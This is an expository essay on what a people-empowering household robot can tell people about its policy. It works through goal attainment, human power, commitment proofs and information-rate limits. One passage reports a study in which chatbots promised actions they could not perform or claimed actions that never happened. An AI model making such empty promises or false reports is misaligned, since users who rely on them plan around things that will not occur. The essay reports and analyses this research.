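# What a robot should tell a person about its policy when it cannot tell everything

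## Robots, policies and human goals

A robot that works alongside people acts on a policy, a rule that determines what it will do in every situation it might meet. Some of those people's plans depend on what the robot will do next, such as whether it will clear the table before dinner or come back with a key. A person who knew the whole policy could plan around it, but a policy for ordinary surroundings is far too long to recite or listen to. The robot or its designer therefore has to choose what to tell people, in what form and when.

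The question in this form goes back to Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (August 2025), they proved that, under idealised assumptions, a robot that aims to widen people's options does best to commit openly to its policy. They conceded that the robot could seldom communicate all the details, and repeated this concession in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (August 2026).

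### A robot, a person and a locked door

Suppose a person is standing in the hall outside a locked workshop late one morning. The key is upstairs, where only a household robot can get it quickly. The workshop also has a back door, reached through the garden, which is open about six days in ten. A courier is coming at noon to collect something from the workshop, so the person has time to either wait for the key or try the back door, but not both.

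A *state* describes everything the robot represents about this small world at one moment, such as where the person, the robot and the key are, which doors are open, and what time it is. At each moment the person and the robot both choose an *action*, and the two actions, together with chance, determine the next state. The robot's *world model* represents which states are possible and how likely each pair of actions is to lead from one state to another. The model can be wrong. If the back door is open only three days in ten, a robot that believes it is open six days in ten will misjudge what the person can do.

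The state also includes any promises the robot has made. Heitzig and Potham treat two physically identical moments as different states if the robot has promised to fetch the key in one and has promised nothing in the other, because the promise rules out some of its later actions. A binding statement of this kind is called a *commitment*.

A *policy* gives an agent's action in every state, or the probability of each action if the agent chooses randomly. "Fetch the key at 11:40" is one entry in a policy. The other entries cover what the robot does if the phone rings while it is on the stairs, if the key is missing from its hook, if the person has already left, and in many other states, most of which will never occur.

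A *goal* is a set of states that a person might want to bring about. The goal "in the workshop by noon" is the set of all states in which the person is in the workshop at noon or earlier, wherever the robot is. Some ordinary wishes do not fit this definition as it stands. "Never enter the room" and "eat an apple after finishing the coffee" depend on the sequence of states, not only the last one. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) point out in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that such wishes become sets of states if each state includes a record of how the world reached it, though this makes the states larger.

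### Measuring what a person can reach

How well placed is the person, in a given state, to reach a given goal? Heitzig and Potham answer with a number between 0 and 1, *goal attainment*, written C. They define it by recursion, which means that the value in one state depends on the values in the states that may follow:

$$C(s,g)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if goal } g \text{ holds in state } s\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if everything ends in } s \text{ without } g\\[2pt] \gamma\;\mathbb{E}\,[\,C(s',g)\,] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

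Here s′ is the next state and γ, the discount, is a number a little below 1 that makes later success count for less. 𝔼 is the average over what might happen next, given the world model's probabilities, the robot's policy, and how the person would act if their goal were g. The result is the probability of reaching the goal, discounted for delay.

Suppose the person walks round, which takes two steps, and γ is 0.9. C is easiest to calculate backwards from the workshop, where it is 1. In the garden, one step short of a door that is open with probability 0.6, C is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. In the hall, a step earlier, it is 0.9 × 0.54, or about 0.49. Setting γ to 1 removes the penalty for delay, so C in the hall is then 0.6, the probability that the door is open. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues set γ to 1 in their worked cases, and the household figures below do the same.

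One C covers one goal. *Human power* combines the values for all the goals on the robot's list into a single figure, in bits:

$$\text{power}(s)=\log_2\sum_{g} C(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

Suppose the list has three goals: being in the hall, being in the garden and being in the workshop. The person is already in the hall (C = 1), can certainly reach the garden (C = 1), and can reach the workshop by the back way with probability 0.6 (C = 0.6). With the exponent ζ set to 2, the sum is 1 + 1 + 0.36 = 2.36, so the person's power is log₂ 2.36 ≈ 1.24 bits. If they could also be sure of reaching the workshop, the sum would be 3 and their power 1.58 bits. In general, a person who can reliably achieve whichever of k goals they choose has log₂ k bits of power, so one bit is a reliable choice between two goals.

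The exponent ζ, the *reliability preference*, sets how much an uncertain goal counts. Heitzig and Potham explain it with coin tosses. One person can pick either of two certain outcomes. Another can pick either of two coins, each of which lands on one of two outcomes, so this person can reach four different outcomes, each with probability one half. If ζ were 1, both sums would be 2 and the two people would have equal power. With ζ at 2, the first person's sum is still 2, or one bit, while the second's is 4 × ¼ = 1, or zero bits. Any ζ above 1 gives the person with certain outcomes more power, and uncertain goals count for less as ζ rises. At ζ = 10, the workshop at 0.6 in the list above would add almost nothing to the sum.

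Heitzig and Potham justify setting ζ to 2 by symmetry. The formula gives log₂ k bits to a person who fully controls which of k outcomes occurs. If each outcome instead occurs with probability 1/k whatever the person does, the formula gives (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which is the exact mirror image, −log₂ k, only when ζ is 2. This argument concerns the formula and does not draw on evidence of how much people mind uncertainty, so a designer with such evidence could reasonably choose another value.

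### A robot that does not guess

Heitzig and Potham deliberately made the formula for power independent of which goal the person actually has. Their robot has a list of possible goals and, for each one, a model of how a person with that goal would behave. For each goal, the robot calculates C by letting the modelled person pursue that goal in the world model while the robot follows its own policy, which stays the same for every goal. It does this without forming a belief about which goal the actual person has.

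In the better-known approach, by contrast, the robot plays an "assistance game": it starts out unsure what the person wants and learns it from interaction. Heitzig and Potham doubt that this can be made reliable, because people change their goals and the same behaviour often fits several goals. They allow for a middle course, in which the robot gives more weight to goals that the person's behaviour makes more likely.

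In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham tested the goal-free version in a simulation on a small grid. A locked door cut the simulated person off from part of the grid. Any open square could be the person's goal, and the robot had no information about which one it was. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way. The grid was tiny and the person was a program, so the result provides little evidence about real houses. It does show that a robot with this objective can learn to help with a key without guessing what the key is for.

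Other researchers had already built assistants that ignore goals, mostly using *empowerment*, which measures in bits how much difference a person's actions can make to future states, regardless of how much the person values those states. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) explains that such an assistant opens up many futures without having to infer which one the person wants, but that a bystander can lose influence while the user gains it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found a different problem in a case they constructed with four goals, three time steps and seven switches that have no bearing on any of the goals. A robot that gives the person control of the switches but blocks the goals provides 9 bits of empowerment, while a robot that lets the person reach any of the four goals with certainty provides about 3.7. Empowerment therefore ranks the robot that blocks the goals well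 above the one that makes them reachable, which is a good argument for building the measure out of C.

C has a weakness of its own, which is that it depends on how the designer lists the person's goals. If the designer enters "tea in the blue mug", "tea in the green mug" and a dozen more as separate goals, tea will outweigh the workshop, a danger Heitzig and Potham acknowledge. The model of the person matters just as much, because C describes how the modelled person would fare, and this applies to the real person only as far as the model is accurate.

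Deciding what to say is harder for a robot that does not guess the person's goal. If it had worked out that the person wanted to reach the workshop, it could say only that the key was coming. Instead, it has to find things to say that would help people with many different goals.

### What the person believes about the key

Suppose the robot's policy is to fetch the key. Waiting in the hall then succeeds for certain, and walking round succeeds with probability 0.6. Heitzig and Potham assume that people see what the robot has done but not the rule behind it, so the person cannot look the policy up. Suppose that, after past mornings, this person thinks the robot is as likely as not to bring the key. They give waiting a 0.5 chance of success, so they walk, and C is 0.6. If the robot has told them that it will bring the key, and they believe it, they wait, and C is 1. On the three-goal list, power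 rises from 1.24 bits to 1.58.

The robot does the same thing in both cases. In the first case, it carries the key down to an empty hall. Its policy affects C through both what the robot does and what the person expects it to do, and telling the person about the policy changes only what they expect.

The person will wait if they think the chance of the key is above 0.6, so the robot's news can be useful without being certain. Bad news can also help. If the robot is going to stay upstairs but the person, out of habit, puts the chance of the key at 0.9, they will wait for nothing unless the robot tells them. If it does, they will go round the back, where they have a 0.6 chance of success.

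So far the person has always picked the option that looks better to them. Real people usually do this, but not always, and Heitzig and Potham model this in a standard way. With some probability the person acts from habit. Otherwise they choose each option with a probability proportional to e^(β × value), where value is the chance of success as they see it. The number β is the *rationality parameter*. When β is zero, the person chooses completely at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability that they choose the option that looks best to them approaches 1. A person with a finite β is *boundedly rational*. The table shows C for the workshop, assuming that the person never acts from habit and that the robot is on its way in every case.

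| β | C if the robot says nothing | C if the robot tells | Gain from telling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| no limit | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Telling a person about the robot's policy has no value if they choose at random whatever they hear, and it has the most value if they reason well. In the second column, C falls as the person gets more rational because their belief is misleading. The more consistently they act on it, the less often they stay in the hall by mistake and meet the robot.

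A single β describes anyone only crudely. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) study how language models learn from people's judgments. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, they object that a fixed β treats every error as random noise of the same size, whereas biases push judgments in particular directions, and more so in some situations than in others. They let β vary between judgments. Heitzig and Potham likewise let it depend on the state, so the person could have a lower β at five minutes to twelve than at eleven o'clock. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and argues that no amount of noise around the best choice can account for all the ways people fall short of it.

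*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) proved that a robot which infers what people want from their choices grows more confident in its conclusions the higher it assumes β to be, even where the choices were mistakes. The robot in the hall doesn't infer what people want, but overestimating β can mislead it in a similar way. If it assumes the person reasons perfectly when their β is really 5, it will estimate the gain from its announcement at 0.40, twice the actual gain.

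## Why a person gains from knowing the robot's policy

In the workshop example, the person's chance of getting in by noon rose from 0.6 to 1 once they knew that the robot would bring the key. More generally, a robot that announces the policy it would have followed anyway never hurts a rational person's chances of reaching a goal, but announcing a different policy can help them more. Heitzig and Potham were therefore right to argue that a robot that wants to widen a person's options should bind itself openly to a complete policy, but wrong to argue that the best policy to announce is the one it would have followed anyway.

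### Proposition 9 and its premises

The claim is Proposition 9 of their 2026 paper. At the start, the robot can either say nothing or commit to any *pure policy*, which specifies one definite action in every state. The robot judges its options by long-term human power, which combines the person's power now and later. Let r\* be the pure policy that scores best if the robot has committed to nothing. According to the proposition, committing to r\* is at least as good as silence or any other commitment, and generically (apart from coincidences in the numbers) it is strictly better.

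The proposition concerns a single, perfectly rational person, with no limit on β. With several people, one person's better-informed plan could get in another's way. The person's goals must not depend on whether the robot has made a commitment. The commitment must be binding, and the person must believe it. Heitzig and Potham formally assume that the person gives some probability to every action the robot has not ruled out, and their proof also relies on the person giving none to the actions it has ruled out. A commitment to a pure policy leaves one action in each state, so the person's belief about the robot is then exactly right. Heitzig and Potham also assume that the robot can convey the whole policy at once and without effort.

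A person who is not perfectly rational can do worse by knowing the robot's policy. Suppose the robot will bring the key and also unbolt the back door, so that waiting succeeds for certain and walking round succeeds with probability 0.9. A person with β = 5 who knows both facts sees two similar options and waits only 62% of the time, which makes C 0.96. If they wrongly think the back door will stay bolted, they wait 99% of the time and C is above 0.99. The false belief helps them because it makes waiting seem much better than walking round. It could not help a perfectly rational person, who would choose the better option however small the difference.

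The robot must also always take the action it rates highest. Elsewhere in the paper, Heitzig and Potham advise against building such a robot, in case its world model is wrong or the measure of power leaves out something important. They prefer one that usually picks the highest-rated action but sometimes picks another. That robot's silent policy is partly random, so committing to a pure policy would change its behaviour as well as announce it.

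### Why announcing the plan does no harm

The sound part of the proof is short. V(r, h) is how well the person achieves some goal when the robot follows policy r and the person follows plan h. If the robot says nothing, it follows r\* and the person follows h₀, the best plan given their guess about the robot, so the result is V(r\*, h₀).

If the robot commits to r\*, it does exactly what it would have done in silence. A person who stuck to h₀ would therefore do exactly as well as before. But the person now knows r\* and can switch to h\*, the best plan against it. So

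$$C_{\text{silent}}=V(r^*,h_0)\;\le\;V(r^*,h^*)=C_{\text{told}}$$

In the workshop example, h₀ is walking round, h\* is waiting, and the two sides of the inequality are 0.6 and 1. It holds for every goal on the robot's list, so the person's power at the moment of the announcement cannot fall either.

Heitzig and Potham then extend their result from goal attainment to long-term power "by induction", and this step has a gap. The commitment leaves the person at least as powerful in each state as they would have been in the matching state without it, but it also changes which states they visit. Suppose the workshop door locks behind anyone who enters and stays locked until evening. A person who knows that the key is coming is certain to get in, but is then stuck there all afternoon. Without the news, they would have walked round and, four times in ten, ended up in the garden with the afternoon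 free. A robot that gives enough weight to the person's power during the afternoon could rate silence higher, even though silence makes the person more likely to miss their goal. The proof therefore supports a conclusion about goal attainment, and about power at the time of the announcement, but not about long-term power in general.

### Two doors

The policy r\* is not always also the best one to announce, as a case that Heitzig and Potham do not discuss shows. A person wants to leave a building that has two doors and has time to try only one. While the person walks, a robot outside opens one of the doors, but the person cannot see which. Door A is locked, so a person who tries it is certain to get through if the robot has opened it and cannot get through otherwise. Door B is stiff but unlocked. A person who tries it gets through with probability 0.8 if the robot has opened it and 0.7 if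 they have to push it open themselves.

| | Person goes to A | Person goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot opens A | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Robot opens B | 0 | 0.8 |

Suppose the robot says nothing and the person thinks the robot is equally likely to open either door. They rate door A at 0.5 and door B at 0.75, so they go to B. The robot can predict this, so it opens B, which makes r\* opening B and C 0.8. If the robot commits to r\*, the person still goes to B and C is still 0.8. If it commits to opening A, the person goes to A and C is 1.0. The only other goal on the list is staying inside, which the person can always reach, so their power is 0.71 bits in the first two cases and 1 bit in the third.

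The appendix proof fails where Heitzig and Potham compare r\* with some other commitment, r†. Let h† be the person's best plan against r†. They show that V(r\*, h†) ≤ V(r\*, h\*), which means that if the robot is following r\*, the person does at least as well by knowing this as by acting as if it were following r†. But they need V(r†, h†) ≤ V(r\*, h\*). The first inequality would imply the second if the robot acted the same way under both commitments, but it does not. If r† is "open A", the inequality they show is 0 ≤ 0.8, while the one they need is 1.0 ≤ 0.8, which is false. The proof in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper has the same gap.

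The claim of a strict gain over silence also fails, because C is 0.8 whether the robot commits to r\* or says nothing. The person heads for B as long as they put the chance of the robot opening A below 8/11 (about 0.73), and slightly different success rates would not change that choice. Telling the truth about r\* brings a strict gain only if it gives the person a reason to act differently.

To find the best commitment, the robot has to work out how the person would respond to each policy it could announce, then choose the policy with the best result. Game theorists have long studied this problem as one of a leader who commits first and a follower who responds. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) gives a small example in which one of the leader's moves gives her a higher payoff than the others whatever the follower does. If both players move at once, she makes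 that move and gets 2. If she commits to a less tempting move, the follower changes his response and she gets 6. The robot that opens B in silence is similar to the leader who moves without committing, because it chooses the best action given what the person expects when it could have changed those expectations.

### Forecasts, promises and partial commitments

The robot could tell the person "I will open door A" as a *forecast*, which describes what it expects to do but leaves it free to do something else, or as a *promise*, which commits it to opening A. In the two-door case, a forecast would work as well as a promise if the person believed it, because once the person is on their way to A, the robot does best by opening A. In Conitzer's game, however, the leader could get 7 instead of 6 by breaking her commitment after the follower has responded to it, so a follower who knows this will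 not trust a mere forecast.

A robot that tries to widen people's options can face a similar temptation to change its plan over time, because it does not guess the person's goal. It may announce at eleven that it will bring the key, then calculate at half past eleven that staying upstairs to start lunch would now make more goals reachable. By then, the person waiting in the hall has already planned around getting the key. They are protected from this change only if the robot's announcement was a promise rather than a forecast.

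Saying "I promise" does not by itself bind a robot. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots 293 requests, such as reminding the user to pay the rent tomorrow. They first tested four small language models with no tools and no information about when they would next run. In 45.9% of replies, the models promised something they could not do or reported an action that had never happened. The rate for a leading commercial model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was 4.4%, though the same model also judged the replies. When the small models had a scheduling tool, their rate fell to 14.8%, but they still made some promises without using it. Those promises changed what the user expected but not what the system would do. A household robot would likewise need something that makes it keep its promises, such as a scheduled task that it cannot cancel.

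The person also has to keep the promise in mind. *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) describes a guide robot, Rackham, that promises to match a visitor's walking pace. Rackham has to make the visitor aware of the promise beforehand and keep showing along the way that it still holds.

Many useful commitments are partial. A person who says "I won't leave the house before noon" rules out some actions and leaves several open. In 2009, the economist Ludovic Renou treated commitments as subsets of the actions open to a player. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that players in games with such commitments can reach better outcomes by ruling out threats that would have kept others from cooperating.

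But a partial commitment can leave the person worse off than silence if it rules out the robot's most useful action without telling the person enough to change their route. Suppose the robot in the two-door case could also open neither door, and it commits only to leaving door B alone. The person now thinks door A is as likely to open as not. They rate A at 0.5 and B at 0.7, so they go to B, where their chance is 0.7. If the robot had said nothing, they would still have gone to B, but the robot would have opened it and their chance would have been 0.8.

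A commitment can also be partial because other people can check only some of what the robot does. Conitzer analyses leaders who earn trust by letting others watch them over time, as a security force does with its patrols. Such a leader can build a reputation only for differences that others can see. If outsiders cannot tell the promised move from the tempting one, they have no reason to believe the promise. In his example, the leader's payoff is then at most 3.5. If outsiders could tell all her moves apart, she could get 6.5 by committing to choose between two of them at random.

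### What the person expects from a silent robot

How much the person gains from a commitment depends on what they would have expected without it. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham modelled a very cautious person, who judges each of their own options by the worst thing the robot might still do. They chose this assumption "not for realism" but because it gives the robot a reason to commit. Ruling out an action can improve the worst case and never makes it worse, whatever the person's goal. In 2026, they instead modelled a person who assigns some probability to every action the robot has not ruled out.

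The two models can give different answers about whether an announcement is worth making. Suppose the robot has brought the key on nine mornings out of ten and will bring it again today. A person who has learned from this waits in the hall, so C is 1 even if the robot says nothing. The cautious person in the 2025 model assumes that no key will come and walks round, so C is 0.6. A robot that uses the 2025 model will therefore calculate that its announcement gains 0.4, when the actual gain is zero. This does no harm if the robot can say as much as it likes, but if it can say only a few things, it may waste them on what the person already expects.

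The cautious person also ignores forecasts, since a forecast rules nothing out. In the 2026 model, forecasts can change a person's beliefs, but the robot then has to estimate those beliefs and may get them wrong. Both models give the same result in the two-door case. The worst outcomes are 0 at door A and 0.7 at door B, so the cautious person also goes to B unless the robot commits to A.

### The cost of being bound

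A binding promise can do harm if the robot's world model leaves out or misjudges an event. The proof of Proposition 9 does not address this harm because a complete policy already includes an action for every state in the model. For example, a robot that commits to a policy containing "Fetch the key, unless there is smoke in the kitchen" can still respond to the smoke.

Some of this trouble would arise even if the robot only made a forecast. Suppose door A has jammed with probability e, and neither the robot nor the person has thought of this. If the robot commits to A, the person's actual chance is 1 − e, compared with 0.8 if it says nothing, so the commitment helps only if e is below 0.2. A forecast would have sent the person to the same jammed door. The commitment itself does harm when the robot discovers the problem in time to respond. For example, if the robot finds that the key on the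 hook is for a different lock, it could unbolt the back door instead, but not if it has committed to an exact list of actions that has it carry the key downstairs.

One remedy is for the robot to promise a result without committing to particular actions. *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Singh and Durfee, 2017) defines a commitment by a set of states, a time and a probability. The agent has a list of models of its surroundings and does not know which is true. It must be in one of the promised states at the stated time with at least the stated probability, whichever model on the list is correct. For example, the robot could promise that the key will be in the hall at 11:45 with probability at least 0.9. That is enough for the person to decide to wait, since walking round succeeds only six times in ten. The robot can still choose another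 route or look for a spare key.

Zhang and colleagues measure the agent's *regret*, which is how far it falls short of the best it could have done under the same commitment if it had known the true model. They prove that the maximum regret of the best policy that uses what the agent learns along the way is no higher than that of the best policy that ignores it. Their guarantee covers only the models on the list, and only the chances as they stood at the start. In one of their examples, an agent commits to reaching a state with probability at least 0.8, but after an unlucky first step no plan can give it that probability. The agent has still kept its commitment, but anyone relying on it is now worse off than they think.

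*Efficient Querying for Cooperative Probabilistic Commitments* (2020) notes that promising only a single time and probability also saves communication and helps the agent cope with surprises, but leaves the other party less certain. The person in the hall, for instance, would not know whether the key might come at 11:20. Another remedy is to make the promise easier to undo. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (2022) lists earlier models in which players can revise their commitments at fixed times, at random moments or by accepting a penalty. But the easier it is for the robot to back out, the less safely the person can plan around its promise.

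A robot can state a promise about one key in a sentence, but Proposition 9 concerns a whole policy. After the proof, Heitzig and Potham concede that the robot cannot communicate every detail of its policy, and add that it will have to decide how to use its limited communication.

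## Why a full policy is too much to tell

Heitzig and Potham give no argument for their concession, but three premises support it. Writing out a policy takes millions of bits even for a small home, people take in at most a few tens of bits a second, and rewording can't make the message much shorter for almost any policy. A robot can therefore convey its whole policy only if the policy is unusually simple or the person can already predict most of it.

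### The length of the table

The most direct way to write down a policy is as a table, with one row for each state and the robot's action beside it. If the robot has four possible actions, each row takes two bits, because two yes/no answers are enough to pick one option out of four. The whole table takes

$$\text{bits}=(\text{number of states})\times\log_2(\text{number of actions})$$

Suppose the robot describes the home with twenty yes/no facts, such as whether the workshop is locked, whether the key is on its hook and whether the phone is ringing. Each fact doubles the number of combinations, so there are 2²⁰ states, or 1,048,576. At two bits per state, a table of the robot's action in each state takes about 2.1 million bits. With thirty facts, it takes about 2.1 billion.

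Leaving out impossible combinations, such as the key being both on its hook and in the person's pocket, shortens the table. But for some goals the state has to include a record of the past. Recording whether the robot helped in each of the last ten hours adds ten facts, which multiplies the number of rows by 1,024. The partly random policies that Heitzig and Potham prefer also need a probability for every action. If the robot rounds these to whole percentages, there are 176,851 ways to divide 100% among four actions, so each row takes about 17 bits instead of 2.

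Describing a real machine's policy takes far more than twenty facts. In *Agent Strategy Summarization*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018) give the example of a self-driving car, whose states combine speed, weather, road conditions, distances and the readings of cameras, radar and laser sensors. Even an experienced driver has never met or imagined many of these states, such as a tyre exploding on the car in front. They conclude that it is typically infeasible to specify what such a system does in every state.

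### How fast people take in information

Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, found that speech carries about 39 bits a second, whatever the language. The French research organisation CNRS describes their method in *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*. Ten native speakers of each of 17 languages read out 15 short texts about daily life. The researchers multiplied the number of syllables per second by the average information in a syllable. A syllable carries less information when the one before it makes it easier to predict. The average ranged from 5 to 8 bits, but people spoke faster in languages whose syllables carried less information, so the bits per second came out nearly equal.

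For a robot reading out its policy, 39 bits a second is too high an estimate, because it still includes much of the redundancy in language (Zheng and Meister, 2024). *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* estimates the rate at about 13 bits a second for a listener following a lecture in English, and about 10 for human behaviour in general. A fast typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

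The table shows how long a person would have to listen, without a break, to a robot with four actions.

| Yes/no facts | Bits in the policy table | Time at 39 bits a second | Time at 10 bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,048 | 53 seconds | 3.4 minutes |
| 20 | 2.1 million | 15 hours | 2.4 days |
| 30 | 2.1 billion | 1.7 years | 6.8 years |
| 40 | 2.2 trillion | 1,800 years | 7,000 years |

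The person also has to remember what they hear. Zheng and Meister cite a contest in which people study binary digits for five minutes and then write them down. The record holder recalled 1,467 digits, or about 5 bits per second of study. The policy table for twenty facts is 1,430 times as long as that. This contest is the closest of their examples to the robot's problem, because in a policy without any pattern each action is as hard to guess as a random digit. Ordinary speech and text are much easier, and Zheng and Meister note that expert typists slow down sharply when typing random letters.

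Some people dispute their estimate of 10 bits a second, mostly because of what it leaves out. It counts only information that changes the outcome of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key slightly harder or blinking between keystrokes does not. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings "airtight" for conscious tasks but said unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates, according to his university's notice, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information flow* (2025). Another neuroscientist, Anthony Zador, told Scientific American that the limit is roughly the pace of casual typing or conversation. He was not involved in the study, though Zheng and Meister thank him for his comments on it.

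Zheng and Meister doubt that people absorb much more unconsciously. They discuss kittens that grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. Even if the kittens' brains fully adapted to a 40-degree range of orientations instead of the usual 180, they learned only about two bits. That example concerns general statistics of what an animal sees, so someone who lives beside a robot might still pick up its habits faster than they could learn them from speech. But listening to a description is a conscious task, so Sauerbrei's reservation does not apply to it.

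The exact rate matters little, because even if people could listen a thousand times faster than anyone has measured, ten more yes/no facts about the home would cancel the gain. Zheng and Meister's figures range from about 5 bits a second to as many as 50 for recognising drawings of objects, and they consider many of them reliable only to within a factor of two. Typing speeds vary too. The New York Times (2024) reported an average of 51 words a minute, which is about 4 bits a second by the same calculation.

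### Why rewording seldom helps

A table is a wasteful way to describe a simple policy. "Always stay upstairs" conveys a million rows in three words. But not every policy can have such a short description, because there are more possible policies than short descriptions.

Suppose a robot's state consists of two yes/no facts and it has two actions to choose from. There are then four states and 16 possible policies, and a table listing the action for each state takes four bits. Only seven messages are shorter than three bits, counting the empty message, the two one-bit messages and the four two-bit messages. Each message must stand for only one policy if the listener is to know which one the robot follows, so at most seven of the 16 policies can be described in fewer than three bits.

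The same count works at any size. If a table takes n bits, there are 2ⁿ policies. The number of messages shorter than n − 10 bits is

$$1+2+4+\dots+2^{\,n-11}=2^{\,n-10}-1$$

which is less than 2ⁿ divided by 1,024. So fewer than one policy in 1,024 has a description that saves more than ten bits. For a table of 2.1 million bits, ten bits is a quarter of a second of speech. Larger savings are rarer still, and each further bit halves the share of policies that can achieve them. The result holds for every language, code or diagram, provided that the robot and the person have settled what each message means beforehand. A cleverer code can give short descriptions to different policies, but not to more of them.

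This count treats all policies alike, but designers don't choose policies at random. Suppose only three of the twenty facts affect what the robot does. There are 1,140 ways to choose three facts from twenty, so identifying them takes about 10 bits. A table for three facts has eight rows of two bits each, which adds 16 bits. The robot can therefore convey the whole policy in about 26 bits, or less than a second of speech. If ten facts matter, it needs about 2,070 bits, or just under a minute. A designer who wants people to know the whole policy could therefore build a robot whose actions depend on only a few facts.

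A robot that tries to widen people's options would do much worse with such a simple policy. Any fact that affects one of the goals on its list might change which action is best, including facts that seldom matter, such as smoke in the kitchen. The counting argument shows that the robot's best policy has a short description only if there is some regularity in the home, in people's goals or in the robot's design, and that the robot cannot count on finding such a regularity. It does not prove that the policy is incompressible.

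### A short objective with long consequences

One possible regularity is the purpose behind the policy. Heitzig and Potham derive their robot's behaviour from five equations, which define goal attainment, one person's power, the combined power of several people, power over time, and the probability of each robot action. The equations fit in a few lines and need only a handful of numbers, such as ζ. In principle, the robot could tell a person the equations and leave the person to work out the rest.

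The equations determine a policy only in combination with the world model, the list of goals and the model of how people behave. The person already knows some of this, for example that a door stays shut until somebody opens it, but would need the robot's version, including its mistakes.

A person who had all of this would still have to calculate. The robot's action now depends on how much power people would have in each state that might follow, which depends on what the robot would do there. Heitzig and Potham assume a world in which no state ever recurs, so a person can start from the final states and work backwards. If the robot and the person each have four actions, there are 16 pairs of actions to consider in every state. With about 1.05 million states, that makes about 16.8 million evaluations for a single goal, which would take 194 days at one per second. Looking only five steps ahead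 does not help much, because there are about a million sequences of five pairs.

Amir and colleagues report that people find it hard to work out how a system will behave from its design. According to the research they review, people's mental models of systems are incomplete and unstable, and people have only a limited ability to "run" these models to predict what a system will do. A short description therefore saves the robot speaking time but leaves the person to calculate what the robot will do. A phone could do the calculation, but the person would have to ask it about one situation after another and would still not know the policy.

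Knowing the robot's purpose does help a person when it points to one obvious action. If the workshop is locked and only the robot can get the key, a person who knows that the robot wants to widen their options can guess that it will bring the key. In the two-door case, even a person who reasons perfectly can't tell from the purpose which door to choose, because the person does best to go to whichever door they expect the robot to open, and the robot does best to open whichever door the person goes to. The robot can solve this with one more bit of information, by saying which door it will open.

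### Words and habits that people share

People give each other complicated instructions in few words. A guest told to "lay the table for six" knows where to put some thirty objects because they already know what a laid table looks like. The instruction only has to pick out one of the arrangements that both people know. Similarly, each character of English text carries only about one bit of information for a reader who knows the language, compared with about 4.8 bits if the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely.

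How much a robot saves by using what people already know depends on how well they can predict its actions. Suppose that in each state the person gives the robot's most likely action a probability of 97% and each of the other three 1%, and that these probabilities are accurate. Telling them the action then takes 0.24 bits on average instead of 2, and the whole table for twenty facts takes about 254,000 bits. The robot in effect describes only the exceptions, but there are about 31,000 of them, and at 39 bits a second the description still takes an hour and 48 minutes. With thirty facts it takes 77 days. Describing the exceptions would take less time if they followed a pattern the person could recognise.

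Shared words also work only where the robot and the person divide up the world in the same way, and Amir and colleagues expect that they often will not. For example, an agent that invests in stocks may base its decisions on current prices, short and long trends, and many kinds of outside events, in a form that does not match the factors its user considers important. A household robot might treat two mornings differently because of a combination of sensor readings that has no name in English. To describe that part of its policy briefly, the robot would first have to teach the person the concept, which adds to the length of the message. Teaching it shortens the message overall only if the robot uses the concept often enough afterwards.

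### Asking when the need arises

Nobody needs the whole policy table at once. A person could ask whether the key is coming, and the robot could answer yes or no, which takes one bit. If people can ask whenever they need to know something, the size of the policy might not seem to matter.

A theorem by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives this idea some support. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, considers two people, Alice and Bob, who have different information and want to estimate the same quantity, which lies between 0 and 1. It could be the person's chance of getting into the workshop by noon if they wait. The robot knows its policy, and the person knows how likely they are to be called away, so neither can work out the chance alone. Alice announces her estimate, Bob revises his in the light of it and announces the result, and so on. Aaronson proves that their estimates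 come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

$$\frac{1}{\delta\,\varepsilon^{2}}$$

messages. For agreement to within a quarter, three times out of four, that is 64 messages. For agreement to within a tenth, nine times out of ten, it is 1,000. The number of states does not appear in the formula, so it makes no difference whether the home has twenty facts or a thousand.

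The proof tracks the average square of the estimates, taken over all the states that Alice and Bob thought possible at the start. As they learn more, their estimates depend more closely on the true state and spread out towards 0 and 1, which raises this average. As long as they disagree by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the average by more than δε². The average cannot exceed 1, because no estimate does, so this much disagreement must end within 1/(δε²) messages.

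An exact estimate could itself take many bits to send, so Aaronson shows that Alice and Bob can instead use two-bit messages: "high", "medium" or "low". Each message compares the sender's estimate with that of an imaginary listener who hears only the conversation. The number of messages still does not depend on the number of states, but his bound is 3,072 times larger. For agreement to within a quarter, three times out of four, the bound is 196,608 messages. Aaronson did not try to make the factor of 3,072 small, and real conversations might need far fewer messages, but the theorem does not guarantee that they will.

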